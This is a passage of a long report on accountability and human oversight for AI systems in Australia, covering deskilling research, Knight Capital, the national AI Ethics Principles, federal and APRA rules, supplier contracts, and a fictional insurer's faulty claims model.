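These figures hold only if the officers can still assess a claim from scratch. Bainbridge argued that skills decay without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring a machine may no longer be experienced at doing the task. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, and they then need more skill than usual.

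She also pointed out that people need time to learn the current state of a process. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, while someone who takes over suddenly has to act on very little information. An officer who inherits a claim from an agent has a similar problem, because she doesn't know what the agent has already promised the claimant. A short, current summary on each file would help, as long as the officer can open the summary when the agent is down.

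Later aviation research partly contradicts Bainbridge on manual skills. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), pilots who use automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at following the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. For a claims office, this is a more serious problem than losing manual skills, because nearly all the work is judgement.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun routinely using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the doctors worked without AI, they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that the comparison does not separate the effect of AI from other changes over time.

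A prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors and found no significant change in their unassisted detection of polyps after they had used AI. The AI had not significantly improved detection by the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

New staff may face a different problem, since they have no old skills to fall back on. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI understood the material less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster. An officer hired after the insurer starts using the system may never learn to assess a roof.

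Even a few minutes of AI help can make it harder for people to work without it. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 for the first 12 problems but not the rest. On the problems without help, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had the AI. The participants were not professionals and had no time to lose a skill, so the result probably reflects motivation more than long-term decline.

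None of this establishes how much skill a claims officer would lose, but practice would take little time. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift. If the insurer's five officers each decided ten claims a week without seeing the recommendation, they would spend about 72 hours a month in total. The insurer could also use those roughly 200 decisions a month as independent checks on the system's accuracy.

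### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because its staff could not stop a faulty system quickly. The system was not AI but conventional automation that followed rules written by programmers. These details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

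In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A change in 2005 had disabled the part that stopped the function once it had bought or sold enough shares. The new code reused the signal that had switched the old function on.

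From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned an error with the old function. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, the faulty server sent millions of extra orders while handling 212 customer orders, which led to 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

Senior staff at Knight saw large holdings build up as soon as trading began. But their monitoring tool did not display the firm's limits or raise alerts, and nothing automatically stopped orders that passed a limit. Knight also had no adequate procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and its engineers tried to find the fault while the system kept trading.

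One attempted fix made the losses worse. The engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, returning them to a version that nobody had tested with the new type of order. Incoming orders then activated the old function on those servers too. Disconnecting all eight servers first would have interrupted customers' trades, but the engineers could then have looked for the fault without losing an average of $10 million a minute. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

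### Restarting

Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live prices. It fixed that desk's system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The SEC criticised Knight for making changes that would only prevent "the exact problem at hand" from recurring.

Before a restart, the fictional insurer should therefore understand the fault well enough to predict when it will occur. If the insurer believes the system mistakes storm damage for wear, it should be able to predict which of 50 unseen roof claims the faulty version will refuse. If nobody can find the cause inside the model, the insurer can only identify the cases where the system fails and keep it away from them.

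Next it has to test the repair. It can run closed claims through the old and new versions and compare the results, including claims unrelated to roofs, because retraining can create new errors. It should withhold some of the 300 wrongly refused claims from the developer, because a perfect score on claims used in training is weak evidence that the new version will handle other claims correctly.

Government agencies must introduce a new version in phases, for example by giving it a fraction of the cases first. A random tenth of the insurer's claims would include only about one affected roof claim a day. The insurer would learn faster whether the repair worked by sending every roof claim through the repaired system while officers decide the same claims independently. It should also release the backlog in batches, because if the repair has failed, a system that clears 4,000 waiting claims overnight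 will repeat the mistake before staff can catch it.

The insurer must also correct its past decisions. Reopening 300 refusals at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours, but if the fault ran for six months, there are 1,800 to reopen, which would take almost all of the five officers' time for a month. Other work will seem more urgent once the system is running normally, so the insurer could restart it only for unaffected claims, which frees the officers, and keep roof claims blocked until they have reopened the last wrong refusal.

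The executive who approves the restart should not be the system's owner. For higher-risk uses, the National Artificial Intelligence Centre recommends an independent review of the test results as well as the accountable person's authorisation. If that person is the head of claims, with thousands of customers waiting, the insurer should also require the chief risk officer's signature. The chief risk officer needs to see both the failed and the successful tests, and must be free to keep the system off.

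## What Australia's accountability principle says and how it has been interpreted

Accountability is the last of the eight AI Ethics Principles that the Australian Government has promoted since 2019. An insurer that makes one person accountable for restarting an AI system is applying this principle. The principle consists of a one-sentence summary and three short paragraphs of explanation. It leaves open to whom a deployer must answer and how much human oversight is enough, among other questions, and later documents have settled only some of them.

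### From the April 2019 draft to the November text

The first version of the principle came from Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. Data61's discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence* (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019), proposed that people and organisations who create and implement an algorithm should be identifiable and accountable for its impacts, "even if the impacts are unintended".

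Access Now (2019), a digital rights organisation, praised this wording in its submission. It warned that companies and governments may try to blame a system whose reasoning nobody can inspect, and said clear accountability is particularly important when a public body hires a contractor to build the system.

The final text of November 2019 is broader than the draft because it covers every phase of a system's life, including daily operation, and adds human oversight. But it omits the draft's phrase about unintended impacts. The word "outcomes" is broad enough to include accidents, and nothing in the text excludes them. Still, the final text leaves the fictional insurer some room to argue that it isn't accountable for refusing 300 valid roof claims a month because it never meant to, an excuse the draft would have ruled out.

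The government also dropped separate draft principles on doing no harm and obeying the law. *Businesses ready to test AI ethics principles*, the launch announcement from the Minister for Industry, Science and Technology, described the new principles as voluntary and complementary to existing obligations and regulations.

### The principle clause by clause

Under the principle, the people responsible for each phase should be identifiable. The fictional insurer would need to know who chose the system, who put it into use, who runs it and who at the developer built it. However, the Australian Government's explanation uses the weaker phrase "identifiable as necessary" and does not specify who is entitled to these people's names. The insurer could arguably comply while keeping the names in an internal file and refusing to give them to a claimant.

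The clause also does not settle how people in different phases share responsibility for one bad outcome. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, the agency that had drafted the principles, and found that they disagreed about this. One thought that the creator of a technology is as responsible for what happens to it as the people who decide how to use it. Another thought this did not apply to projects still in research and development. Others stressed how little control developers have after handing a system over. In one case, a client had agreed to the criteria for a system's recommendations but then used different criteria to make its decisions. The interviews covered a single organisation, but they suggest that the fictional insurer should not assume its developer will accept responsibility for the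 roof refusals.

The principle says that those responsible should answer for outcomes. It refers to both organisations and individuals, so a company remains accountable even if it names a responsible manager. But it does not specify any consequences or what Bovens calls a forum, a body that can question the person and pass judgement. The principle would therefore allow a head of claims to explain refused claims only to her own deputies, which would make her accountable in name only. On legal responsibility, it says only that the application of legal principles is "still developing".

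The principle also says organisations should have mechanisms for accountability before and after a system's design, development, deployment and operation. For a deployer, this means choosing the responsible person before buying the system, and keeping records after retiring it so that someone can still explain past decisions, such as a refusal. The principle does not list any mechanisms, so a log, a committee or an annual report might each qualify, even if no one used it.

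The organisation and the individual accountable for a decision "must consider the appropriate level of human control or oversight". This requires them to think about oversight but not to provide any particular amount. The summary sentence goes a little further by calling for organisations to enable human oversight. For decisions that significantly affect rights, the seventh principle, on contestability, also calls for "an effective system of oversight" that makes appropriate use of human judgement. An insurer that checked ten claims a month could argue that it had complied with all three passages, because none sets a minimum.

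Finally, systems with a significant impact on a person's rights should be "accountable to external review", which includes giving oversight bodies timely, accurate and complete information. Although the wording makes the system accountable, only the organisation can answer to a regulator or be penalised, so the duty has to fall on the organisation. The text does not specify which impacts count as significant, who should do the reviewing or whether the reviewer can order changes. At the fictional insurer, a claimant could take a refused roof claim to AFCA, the financial ombudsman, but it is unclear whether that would be enough or whether someone outside the company should also examine the system as a whole.

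### A trial at IAG

At the launch, five companies, including National Australia Bank, Commonwealth Bank and Telstra, signed up to test the principles. The insurer IAG later piloted them on one of its projects. *Predictive Total Loss* (Dolman, Sakai and You, 2021) describes that pilot in detail.

An insurer writes off a car when it is too badly damaged to be worth repairing. These claims took IAG about 15 days on average, and for much of that time customers did not know whether they would need another car. IAG built a model that predicts a write-off from the information available when the customer lodges the claim. If a write-off looks likely, the system texts the customer a link to an explanation of what would happen next.

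IAG set the threshold high, so that about 90% of the warnings would be right. By the time of the paper, it had sent about 5,000 warnings, which implies that roughly 500 were wrong, but it had received no significant complaints about them.

One "business owner" was responsible for the system's objectives, its design and any problems, and had to sign off every material update. The team that built the model monitored its results, noticed a small loss of accuracy soon after launch and adjusted the threshold. IAG also deliberately limited the system's power, so that it could inform customers but not decide a claim.

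The pilot shows that a company can implement the clauses on identifiable people and continuing mechanisms without much difficulty. It was a much easier test of the other clauses, because the system only sent information. IAG therefore concluded that the system did not significantly affect customers, and relied on its ordinary complaints process for any challenges. The fictional insurer could not draw the same conclusion about a system that recommends refusing claims.

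### Roles, forums and incentives

The Gradient Institute, a non-profit research body, wrote *Implementing Australia's AI Ethics Principles* with CSIRO for the National Artificial Intelligence Centre (Reid, O'Callaghan and Lu, 2023). The guide calls accountability a "meta-principle" because it can help an organisation follow the other seven principles. It defines accountability much as Bovens does, with a clear scope of responsibility for each accountable party.

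They then describe who should do what inside an organisation. The board is ultimately accountable for what the organisation and its AI systems do. System owners balance goals such as revenue and fairness, and must be able to justify important design choices to senior management. Developers explain the system's limits and look for unintended behaviour. A governance committee can check whether the system matches its stated objectives and the organisation's values. These responsibilities also apply to purchased systems, because the buyer is still responsible for how the system operates.

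At the fictional insurer, the head of claims would own the system and answer to the board. If developers had turned "treat storm damage fairly" into a numerical target, they would have to tell her what the target left out.

Reid and colleagues also recommend independent external audits and positive incentives. They suggest giving the same person both the business and the ethical objectives, so that she has no reason to favour one over the other. If the insurer judged its head of claims only on costs and made the risk team responsible for wrong refusals, she would gain from refusing doubtful claims. Giving her targets for both costs and wrong refusals would reduce that temptation, provided that her bonus depended on both.

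Most of this accountability is internal to the company. Even the external auditor works for the organisation that commissioned the audit, and the claimants whose refused claims the auditor examines may never see the report.

### Responsibility for every output

The Australian Department of Finance's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) applies the principles to federal, state and territory governments. It contains four practices on accountability:

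- **8.1:** clearly identified roles and lines of accountability oversee the use of AI.
- **8.2:** all staff understand their duties and the limits of the system, with the help of policies, procedures and training.
- **8.3:** staff can express concerns, and there are processes for escalating them to the accountable people.
- **8.4:** governments avoid relying too heavily on AI, and make sure that someone flags and addresses incorrect outputs.

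Practice 8.3 sets out an escalation route, which the principle lacks. According to the Australian Department of Finance, governments "remain responsible for all outputs generated by AI systems" under practice 8.4. For governments, this restores much of what the 2019 draft said about unintended impacts, because they are responsible for an output whether or not anyone intended it.

The Department notes, however, that not every use of AI needs all of the practices applied in detail. An agency that used the fictional insurer's system for disaster payments would struggle to justify an exemption, but one that used AI to sort meeting notes could reasonably do less.

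### Named people and supply chains

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) turned the principles into actions for all organisations, with a focus on deployers. The first of its ten guardrails covers accountability across the organisation, and the fifth covers human control of each system. In October 2025 the National Artificial Intelligence Centre condensed the guardrails into six practices and extended them to developers. Accountability is now practice 1, and human oversight is practice 6.1.

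| Subject | 2024 standard | 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate accountability | Leaders, who cannot delegate or outsource it | The organisation |
| Each AI system | A suitably competent person with authority to oversee and intervene | Documented accountability for development, deployment and continuing human control |
| Support | Tools and resources for that person | Defined competencies and authority, appropriate skills and the necessary resources |
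| Suppliers | Agreement on who monitors, who fixes faults, and who intervenes and when | Documented accountability among model developers, system developers and deployers |
| Breaches of policy | Documented consequences for people who exceed the organisation's limits on risk | Much the same |
| Human oversight | Meaningful oversight throughout the system's life | Oversight throughout its life, with training on when to intervene |

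The requirement for authority and resources prevents organisations from naming an accountable person who can't do the job, which is a common evasion. Suppose the fictional insurer names a junior manager, but she needs the IT department's permission to pause the system and has no budget for checking samples. The insurer might satisfy the 2019 principle because she is identifiable, but it would not satisfy guardrail 5 because she couldn't intervene effectively or find out when she needed to.

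Different companies often control different phases of a system's life, and identifying a person for each phase does not settle who has to act when something goes wrong. Under the supply-chain provisions in practice 1.2, organisations should document who is accountable for monitoring, for human intervention, and for handling faults and contested outcomes. Developers should also document their obligations to the companies that use their products, including how they will disclose risks and changes.

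For the roof fault, the fictional insurer could agree to monitor refusals by type of damage, the system's developer to investigate within two working days, and the model's developer to give notice of every update. If nobody investigated, it would be clear that the system's developer had been responsible for doing so. Because the guidance is voluntary, suppliers don't have to accept these terms, so the insurer has to negotiate them into the contract before it signs. A large developer may offer a small deployer only its standard terms.

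The change at the top of the table is less helpful. The organisation is ultimately accountable, but that wording makes it easier for an executive to avoid personal responsibility than the older rule about leaders did. An insurer would do well to keep both. It can record the names in its AI register, an inventory that, under the 2025 guidance, should list the people accountable for each system.

Neither document fully covers consequences. Both address staff who break the organisation's policies, but the 300 wrong refusals could happen even if everyone followed those policies. The insurer would then have to decide for itself what happens to the accountable executive. The guidance defines accountability as being answerable for "actions, decisions and performance", but the definition does not specify to whom.

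The amount of oversight also remains a matter of judgement. Practice 6.1 covers training on a system's capabilities, limitations and ways of failing, as well as the means to intervene that developers should build in. It doesn't specify how many decisions a person should see or how quickly they should be able to stop the system.

### The principle's present standing

All eight principles have been voluntary from the start. On its page about them, last updated on 2 December 2025, the Australian Government describes their role in the past tense, saying they "guided" businesses and governments and "aimed to help" them achieve safer and fairer results. According to the page, the 2025 guidance "evolves" both the principles and the ten guardrails. The page still carries the principles' full text and does not describe them as withdrawn. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre says its six practices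 align with them.

The principles also remain part of the rules and guidance for government. In March 2026 the Australian Government Architecture, a reference for federal agencies' digital work, still listed all eight and linked to the full text. The national framework organises its practices under the same headings. FST's *DTA pilots AI assurance framework with select depts., agencies* reported that a draft federal assurance process in 2024 had agencies assess each use of AI against the principles and compare it with non-AI alternatives.

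A private insurer should therefore start with the 2025 guidance and use the principle as background, while a federal agency still needs to work with the principle. Some agencies and regulated companies also have binding duties to appoint accountable people, regardless of the principles' status.

### The case against voluntary principles

Clarke (2019), an Australian consultant who writes on privacy and data surveillance, published a harsh assessment within days of the launch. He compared the Australian text with a list of 50 principles he had compiled from many sets of AI principles, and found that it adequately covered 13, partly or weakly covered 19 and missed 18. By the same method, the European Commission's 2019 guidelines scored 37 out of 50. Clarke also did the scoring himself, so the totals depend heavily on his view of what belongs in such a document.

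His main objection, which does not depend on the score, is that the principles harm the public because "dangerous forms and applications of AI" can claim the protection of government guidelines. The fictional insurer, for example, could announce that it follows Australia's AI Ethics Principles, name an owner for its system and decide that checking ten claims a month is "appropriate". This might reassure customers, even though nobody outside the company had checked that it follows the principles and no regulator could penalise it for breaching them. Following the voluntary principles would protect only the company's reputation, because it would not excuse unlawfully refusing a claim.

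Clarke wanted a credible regulatory framework and enforcement of at least baseline standards. ACCAN, which represents communications consumers, had also argued during the consultation that compliance and enforcement procedures were necessary. InnovationAus reported that Paul Shetler, a former head of the government's Digital Transformation Office, saw the launch as a public relations exercise that would not change how companies behaved.

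Supporters of flexible guidance point to the variety of AI systems. Dawson and colleagues argued that no single solution fits them all, and that organisations should choose suitable tools from a set that includes impact assessments, reviews and ways to seek a remedy. For example, Clarke's list calls for human review of decisions before anyone acts on them, but having a person approve each of IAG's text messages would have delayed a useful warning, and a wrong one seems to have done little harm. The experiments on human reviewers also give reason to doubt that a fixed rule requiring such review would always improve decisions.

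The government can also change guidance quickly. It released the safety standard in September 2024 and replaced it 13 months later, after many businesses asked for something shorter and easier to use. Parliament would probably have taken longer to amend a law.

These are good reasons to let the amount of human control vary between systems, but much weaker reasons to leave it unclear who is accountable, to whom and with what consequences. Even IAG's low-risk system had an owner, and a company could easily also name someone entitled to question that owner.

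### What organisations do in practice

The best available evidence on whether organisations follow such principles comes from the Responsible AI Index, a survey of organisations across sectors. According to the National Artificial Intelligence Centre, 78% of respondents to the 2025 Index agreed with statements about ethical AI performance, but only 29% had implemented the relevant practices. The top category, "Leading", included 12% of organisations, up from 2024. The Gradient Institute's *IAG sponsors 2nd edition of Responsible AI Index* reports a similar gap in an earlier edition.

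Clarke and Shetler would have predicted this gap of 49 percentage points, but it doesn't prove that the principles helped companies look responsible without acting, or that they had no effect. Without the principles, fewer than 29% might have acted. The figures also cover responsible AI practices in general rather than accountability alone, and they predate the October 2025 guidance. Still, they show that a company's agreement with the principles is weak evidence that it has acted on them. A customer or business partner would learn more by asking who is responsible for the system and when that person last changed or stopped it.

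Smaller organisations had more trouble with practices that take a lot of resources, and confidence fell among those with 20 to 99 employees. In a company of that size, the same manager may choose the system, run it and handle the complaints. Naming her as the accountable person is easier than finding someone who knows enough to question her and does not report to her.

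## Naming the people who answer for an AI system

The accountability principle leaves organisations to decide whom to name. Federal agencies and financial companies have more specific rules, while most other businesses rely on voluntary guidance and their contracts with suppliers.

### Officials and owners in federal agencies

Most federal agencies must follow the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), whose second version took effect on 15 December 2025. Under the first version, each agency named one or more "accountable officials" to answer for how it implemented the policy. But the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials* did not make these officials responsible for the agency's AI uses, so an agency could name an official and still have nobody to answer for a system that, for example, wrongly refused disaster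 payments.

The second version adds an "accountable use case owner" for each use of AI the policy covers. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, the owner must register the use, assess its impact, monitor it regularly and revisit the assessment when necessary. The accountable official still answers for the policy as a whole and deals with the DTA.

The Digital Transformation Agency applies the policy to any use that could cause more than insignificant harm, would materially influence an administrative decision, or might significantly affect the public without human review. The policy also covers systems designed to use personal or classified data, but not incidental tools such as grammar checkers. For a general tool like Microsoft Copilot, an agency may appoint one owner for all uses or a separate owner for each. Having one owner is simpler, but she would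 answer for uses she doesn't know about, such as when a colleague in another division summarises medical reports.

Each agency must keep an internal register of these uses and share it with the DTA every six months. For each use, the register must include at least:

- its name, reference number, description and type of AI
- its stage of life, area of work and pattern of use
- how far the agency has applied the AI technical standard
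- the owner's name and email address
- why the policy covers it
- its risk ratings before and after new safeguards, and the date of the latest assessment
- for high-risk uses, the dates of the last and next reviews.

The list omits who can stop the system and when each owner took over. Such posts change hands. *Department of Education*, an APS AI Tracker page that follows the department's public AI statement, shows that the department named a new accountable official in April 2026. If an agency overwrites an owner's name, it may later be unable to tell who was responsible when the system refused a particular payment. Agencies are allowed to add fields, so they could easily fix both omissions. However, the register is internal, so a person whose payment was refused cannot look up the owner.

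### The person who makes the decision

The owner of an AI system need not be the official who decides each case. *Human-centred values*, a page of the Digital Transformation Agency's impact-assessment guidance, recommends ways to keep the agency or the decision-maker responsible when AI contributes to a decision. Under this guidance, agencies should consider whether the decision-maker can override the AI, what she needs to know about its limits and methods, how to leave her the final discretion where appropriate, and what records to keep of her reasoning.

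An official who can't do these things may also fail to meet a legal duty to decide. If legislation requires a minister to make a decision, a minister who relies on an AI output without properly validating it may not have made that decision, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025). Agencies only "should consider" keeping records of reasons, so an agency could consider it and decide not to. An official who had to explain a refusal a year later would then be relying on memory.

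The guidance also suggests recording who chose the system, who interprets its outputs, who starts and stops it in normal use, who monitors it, and who can stop it in an emergency. It advises agencies to spread these roles among several people where feasible, provided those people are skilled and senior enough.

### Extra steps for high-risk uses

Agencies rate the risk of each use twice, first with only the agency's standard controls (inherent risk) and then with new safeguards taken into account (residual risk). If the inherent risk is high, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) requires the agency to report its reasons, the proposed safeguards and the residual risk to the accountable official. A designated board or senior executive must govern the use. Once the agency decides to go ahead, it must notify the DTA and review the use at least every 12 months.

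The notice should describe the type of AI, its intended application, any sensitivities, and how the agency arrived at the rating. The DTA does not intend the notice to prevent agencies from adopting the system. A new AI Review Committee can advise on uses whose residual risk is high before agencies deploy them. It can also advise on serious incidents, but only after the agency has finished its own response. As GovTech Review's *Federal government announces new AI Review Committee* reports, the advice is not binding and agencies remain responsible. The DTA and the committee can therefore question an agency, but any consequences for the people involved must come from others, such as the agency's head, a minister or a court.

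It is too early to tell how well these rules work. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to appoint owners and create registers, and until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing uses they have not yet assessed. According to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*, the department listed most of the policy's requirements as "in development" in January 2026, with due dates as late as December.

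### When ownership is split or delegated

The DTA recommends that agencies consider splitting ownership, for example between their business and technology areas. The DTA itself has two accountable officials, according to ANU Cybernetics, part of the Australian National University. Splitting the role makes sense because few managers understand both disaster payments and machine learning.

However, splitting accountability between a business owner and a technology owner can leave each with an excuse. Suppose an agency's system wrongly refuses payments to people who live in caravans. The business owner can blame the model, while the technology owner can say nobody told him caravans counted as homes. Both may be right, but nobody answers to the people who were refused. The agency could avoid this by dividing the tasks but making one owner answer for wrong refusals, whatever the cause.

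Delegation is less of a problem. The DTA allows owners to delegate their "actions", which suggests that they still answer for the results, although the standard does not state this explicitly. Britain's rules for senior managers in finance are clearer. ASFA's *FAR Lessons from UK Enforcement* (2025) explains that these managers must take reasonable steps to delegate only to an appropriate person and to oversee the delegation effectively. An Australian owner could follow the same rule by meeting her delegate each month and reviewing some of the refused cases herself.

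The Australian Capital Territory Government's *DRAFT ACT AI Policy and Assurance Framework* would separate roles more strictly by requiring four different people to serve as responsible officers for each eligible project. This would make it harder for one person to hide a problem, but a small agency may not have four suitable people.

People in separate oversight roles also need enough independence to disagree. According to the Department of Finance's *Chief AI Officers* (2025), federal agencies had to appoint a chief AI officer by July 2026 to drive adoption, while accountable officials kept responsibility for governance, assurance and oversight. According to iTnews' *Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers*, the accountable official at the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade is the chief information officer, and the chief AI officer reports to him despite being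 supposed to challenge his decisions. Someone in that position may fear that challenging him will lead to a poor performance review.

### The prudential regulator's letter

In late 2025 APRA, the prudential regulator, examined how selected large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees used AI. It published its findings on 30 April 2026 in a letter to every company it regulates (Pollock, 2026, *APRA warns super funds about AI-related risk management and governance*). The letter describes weaknesses in "many" or "few" companies without giving numbers, so it is better evidence of which problems occur than of how common they are.

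APRA (2026) found that boards were keen on the benefits of AI, but many still lacked the technical literacy to challenge management about its risks. They relied too heavily on vendor presentations and summaries and did not look closely enough at unpredictable model behaviour or the effect on critical operations. A vendor could truthfully tell the fictional insurer's board that its system was 97% accurate, and the directors might never learn that the other 3% were 300 valid roof claims.

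Companies also relied on samples and one-off checks. Few had continuous monitoring that would detect drift or bias quickly, and many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills to examine AI. Daily sampling is still useful, but an annual review of 300 files might not catch a fault until the following year.

APRA expects boards to understand AI well enough to set direction and challenge management, and to oversee clearly defined triggers for acting when a system does not work as expected. Where AI supports a critical operation, the company needs a credible fallback. It should also have:

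- an owner for each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning
- an inventory of its AI tools and uses
- human involvement in high-risk decisions
- monitoring that is continuous and proportionate to how critical the use is.

APRA leaves companies to judge which decisions are high-risk and how much human involvement is enough. The fictional insurer should treat refusals of emergency accommodation as high-risk, but could reasonably leave out a $300 claim for spoiled food.

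APRA was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage", according to RegTech Analyst's *APRA calls for better AI risk management in finance* (2026). But its existing standards apply to AI, and it warned that it would take stronger supervisory action, and enforcement action where appropriate, against companies that managed the risks poorly. Wood's *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags* (2026) reported that APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, said in November that two of APRA's three concerns about AI had escalated.

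### The Financial Accountability Regime

In financial companies, named executives also have personal duties under the Financial Accountability Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and superannuation trustees since March 2025. None of the duties described in APRA and ASIC's *Financial Accountability Regime* (2026) is specific to AI, but the responsibilities of a company's "accountable persons" must together cover all its operations. A senior executive must therefore be responsible for an insurer's claims system.

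Accountable persons must act with integrity, skill, care and diligence, and deal openly with regulators. They must also take reasonable steps to prevent material breaches of certain laws and damage to the company's prudential standing. These duties concern their own conduct, so a system's mistakes do not automatically put an executive in breach. If the fictional insurer wrongly refused 300 roof claims, a head of claims who had set triggers and acted on them would have a much stronger defence than one who had only read the vendor's summary.

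The regulators do not prescribe how many people a company should register. They warn that registering many less senior people may dilute accountability, and that registering too few may concentrate it in executives who do not really control the work. The manager who runs an AI system from day to day is therefore probably too junior to register, even though she knows it best. Under the earlier banking regime, APRA proposed that all executives who shared a responsibility be equally accountable for it, according to InvestorDaily's *Financial institutions told to heighten accountability*.

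General insurers that meet the $10 billion asset threshold must give the regulators a signed statement of each accountable person's responsibilities and a map of reporting lines. The statements must reflect who is accountable in practice. According to Martin (2026), in *APRA and ASIC scrap two FAR reporting requirements*, the maps have not had to show who reports directly to each accountable person since 13 November 2026. This reduces paperwork for about 4,500 people but leaves their duties unchanged.

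The regime also attaches consequences to failure, which the accountability principle does not. A company must defer at least 40% of an accountable person's variable pay, such as a bonus, for at least four years, and must reduce that pay if the person fails in their duties. On a $200,000 bonus, the company would hold back at least $80,000, which it could still cut if a fault came to light three years later. Deferred amounts below $50,000 are exempt, so a company that defers the minimum need not hold back any of a bonus under $125,000. Regulators can also disqualify a person who breaches their duties, or direct the company to reassign their responsibilities.

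### What a contract can and cannot pass to a supplier

A deployer can pay a supplier to do some of the oversight, such as monitoring a model or investigating faults. It can also require the supplier to report incidents and model updates, and to allow it to audit the system. Under an indemnity, the supplier promises to cover certain losses from a failure.

None of these terms makes the supplier answerable to the deployer's customers or regulators. The fictional insurer's claimants bought their policies from the insurer, so sending them to a developer they have never heard of would be a poor answer. The head of claims would still have to explain to the board why nobody noticed the refusals.

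Indemnities usually have limits. Suppose the roof fault ran for six months and led to 1,800 wrong refusals. Reopening them takes 600 hours, which costs $36,000 at the $15 per quarter-hour assumed earlier. If rain damage caused by the delay averages $500 a claim, the insurer also owes $900,000 in compensation. If the supplier's liability is capped at $300,000, the insurer would bear at least $636,000 of the $936,000 total. This excludes the payments for the original roof damage, which the insurer always owed.

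Information is often worth more than the indemnity, since early notice of a model change might prevent most of those refusals. Besides the gaps on incident reporting and model changes described earlier, APRA found limited evidence of contract terms on audit rights or changes to data handling. Some companies also depended heavily on one provider for several uses of AI, and few had robust contingency plans or had tested how they would replace a critical provider. Eighty of APRA's top 100 service providers are offshore, according to *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks* (Recamara, 2026).

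The supplier may depend on companies that the deployer has no contract with. If the fictional insurer's developer uses another company's language model, the developer can't give notice of an update it hasn't been told about. The insurer should therefore require its developer to obtain the same notice from the model's supplier. APRA and ASIC's joint paper on advanced AI, *Insights from the APRA-ASIC Industry Roundtables* (2026), lists clear accountability between a company and its providers as evidence that the company is prepared.

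A retailer that uses AI to screen job applicants is subject to neither APRA's standards nor the government policy. It could still borrow wording from the DTA's model clauses for agencies' AI contracts. If the supplier rejects that wording, the retailer can run its own test applications each week, or use the system only for tasks where an unannounced change would do little harm.

### A responsibility table for the fictional insurer

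The fictional insurer can set out its arrangement on one page, with a named person and a deputy for each role. The head of claims answers for most of the work, but it is checked by people who report to someone else. The chief risk officer answers to the board for the quality of the risk team's checks. When a new person takes over a role, the insurer should record the date and keep the old version of the page.

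| Task | Who operates | Who can stop | Who answers, and to whom | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the system and its limits | Manager of the AI system | Chief risk officer, by refusing its release | Head of claims, to the board | An independent reviewer of the test results |
| Deciding claims | Claims officers, with the system's recommendations | Any officer for one claim; the officer on duty for the whole system | Head of claims, to the board | An assessor in the risk team, on ten random claims a day |
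| Updating the model | The developer | Manager of the AI system, by reversing the update or pausing the system | Head of claims, to the board | Risk team, by rerunning closed claims |
| Handling complaints | Complaints manager | Complaints manager, by holding similar refusals | Chief executive, to the board | Risk team for patterns; the external ombudsman for disputes that claimants bring |
| Responding to a critical failure | Incident commander | Officer on duty, without asking permission | Chief executive, to the board and regulators | Internal audit, after the incident |
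| Restarting the system | Manager of the AI system | Chief risk officer, by refusing to sign | Head of claims, to the board | Risk team, on claims the developer has not seen |

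## Who answers in law when an overseen system causes harm

The fictional insurer can decide who answers to its board, but it can't decide who is legally responsible for harm. Courts and regulators will ask who broke a rule, who has to pay and whether anyone deserves punishment. After Robodebt, an Australian welfare debt scheme, the government admitted acting unlawfully and repaid the money, but few individuals faced serious consequences.

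### How Robodebt produced false debts

The Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover what it believed were overpayments to welfare recipients. The scheme was rule-based automation, not AI. It used no trained model, and its central step was simple division. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, traced the scheme's history in its *Report* (2023).

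A person's welfare payment depended on her earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually showed only a total for a longer period, often a year. If that total did not match what she had reported, and she did not supply better evidence, the system spread the total evenly across the fortnights.

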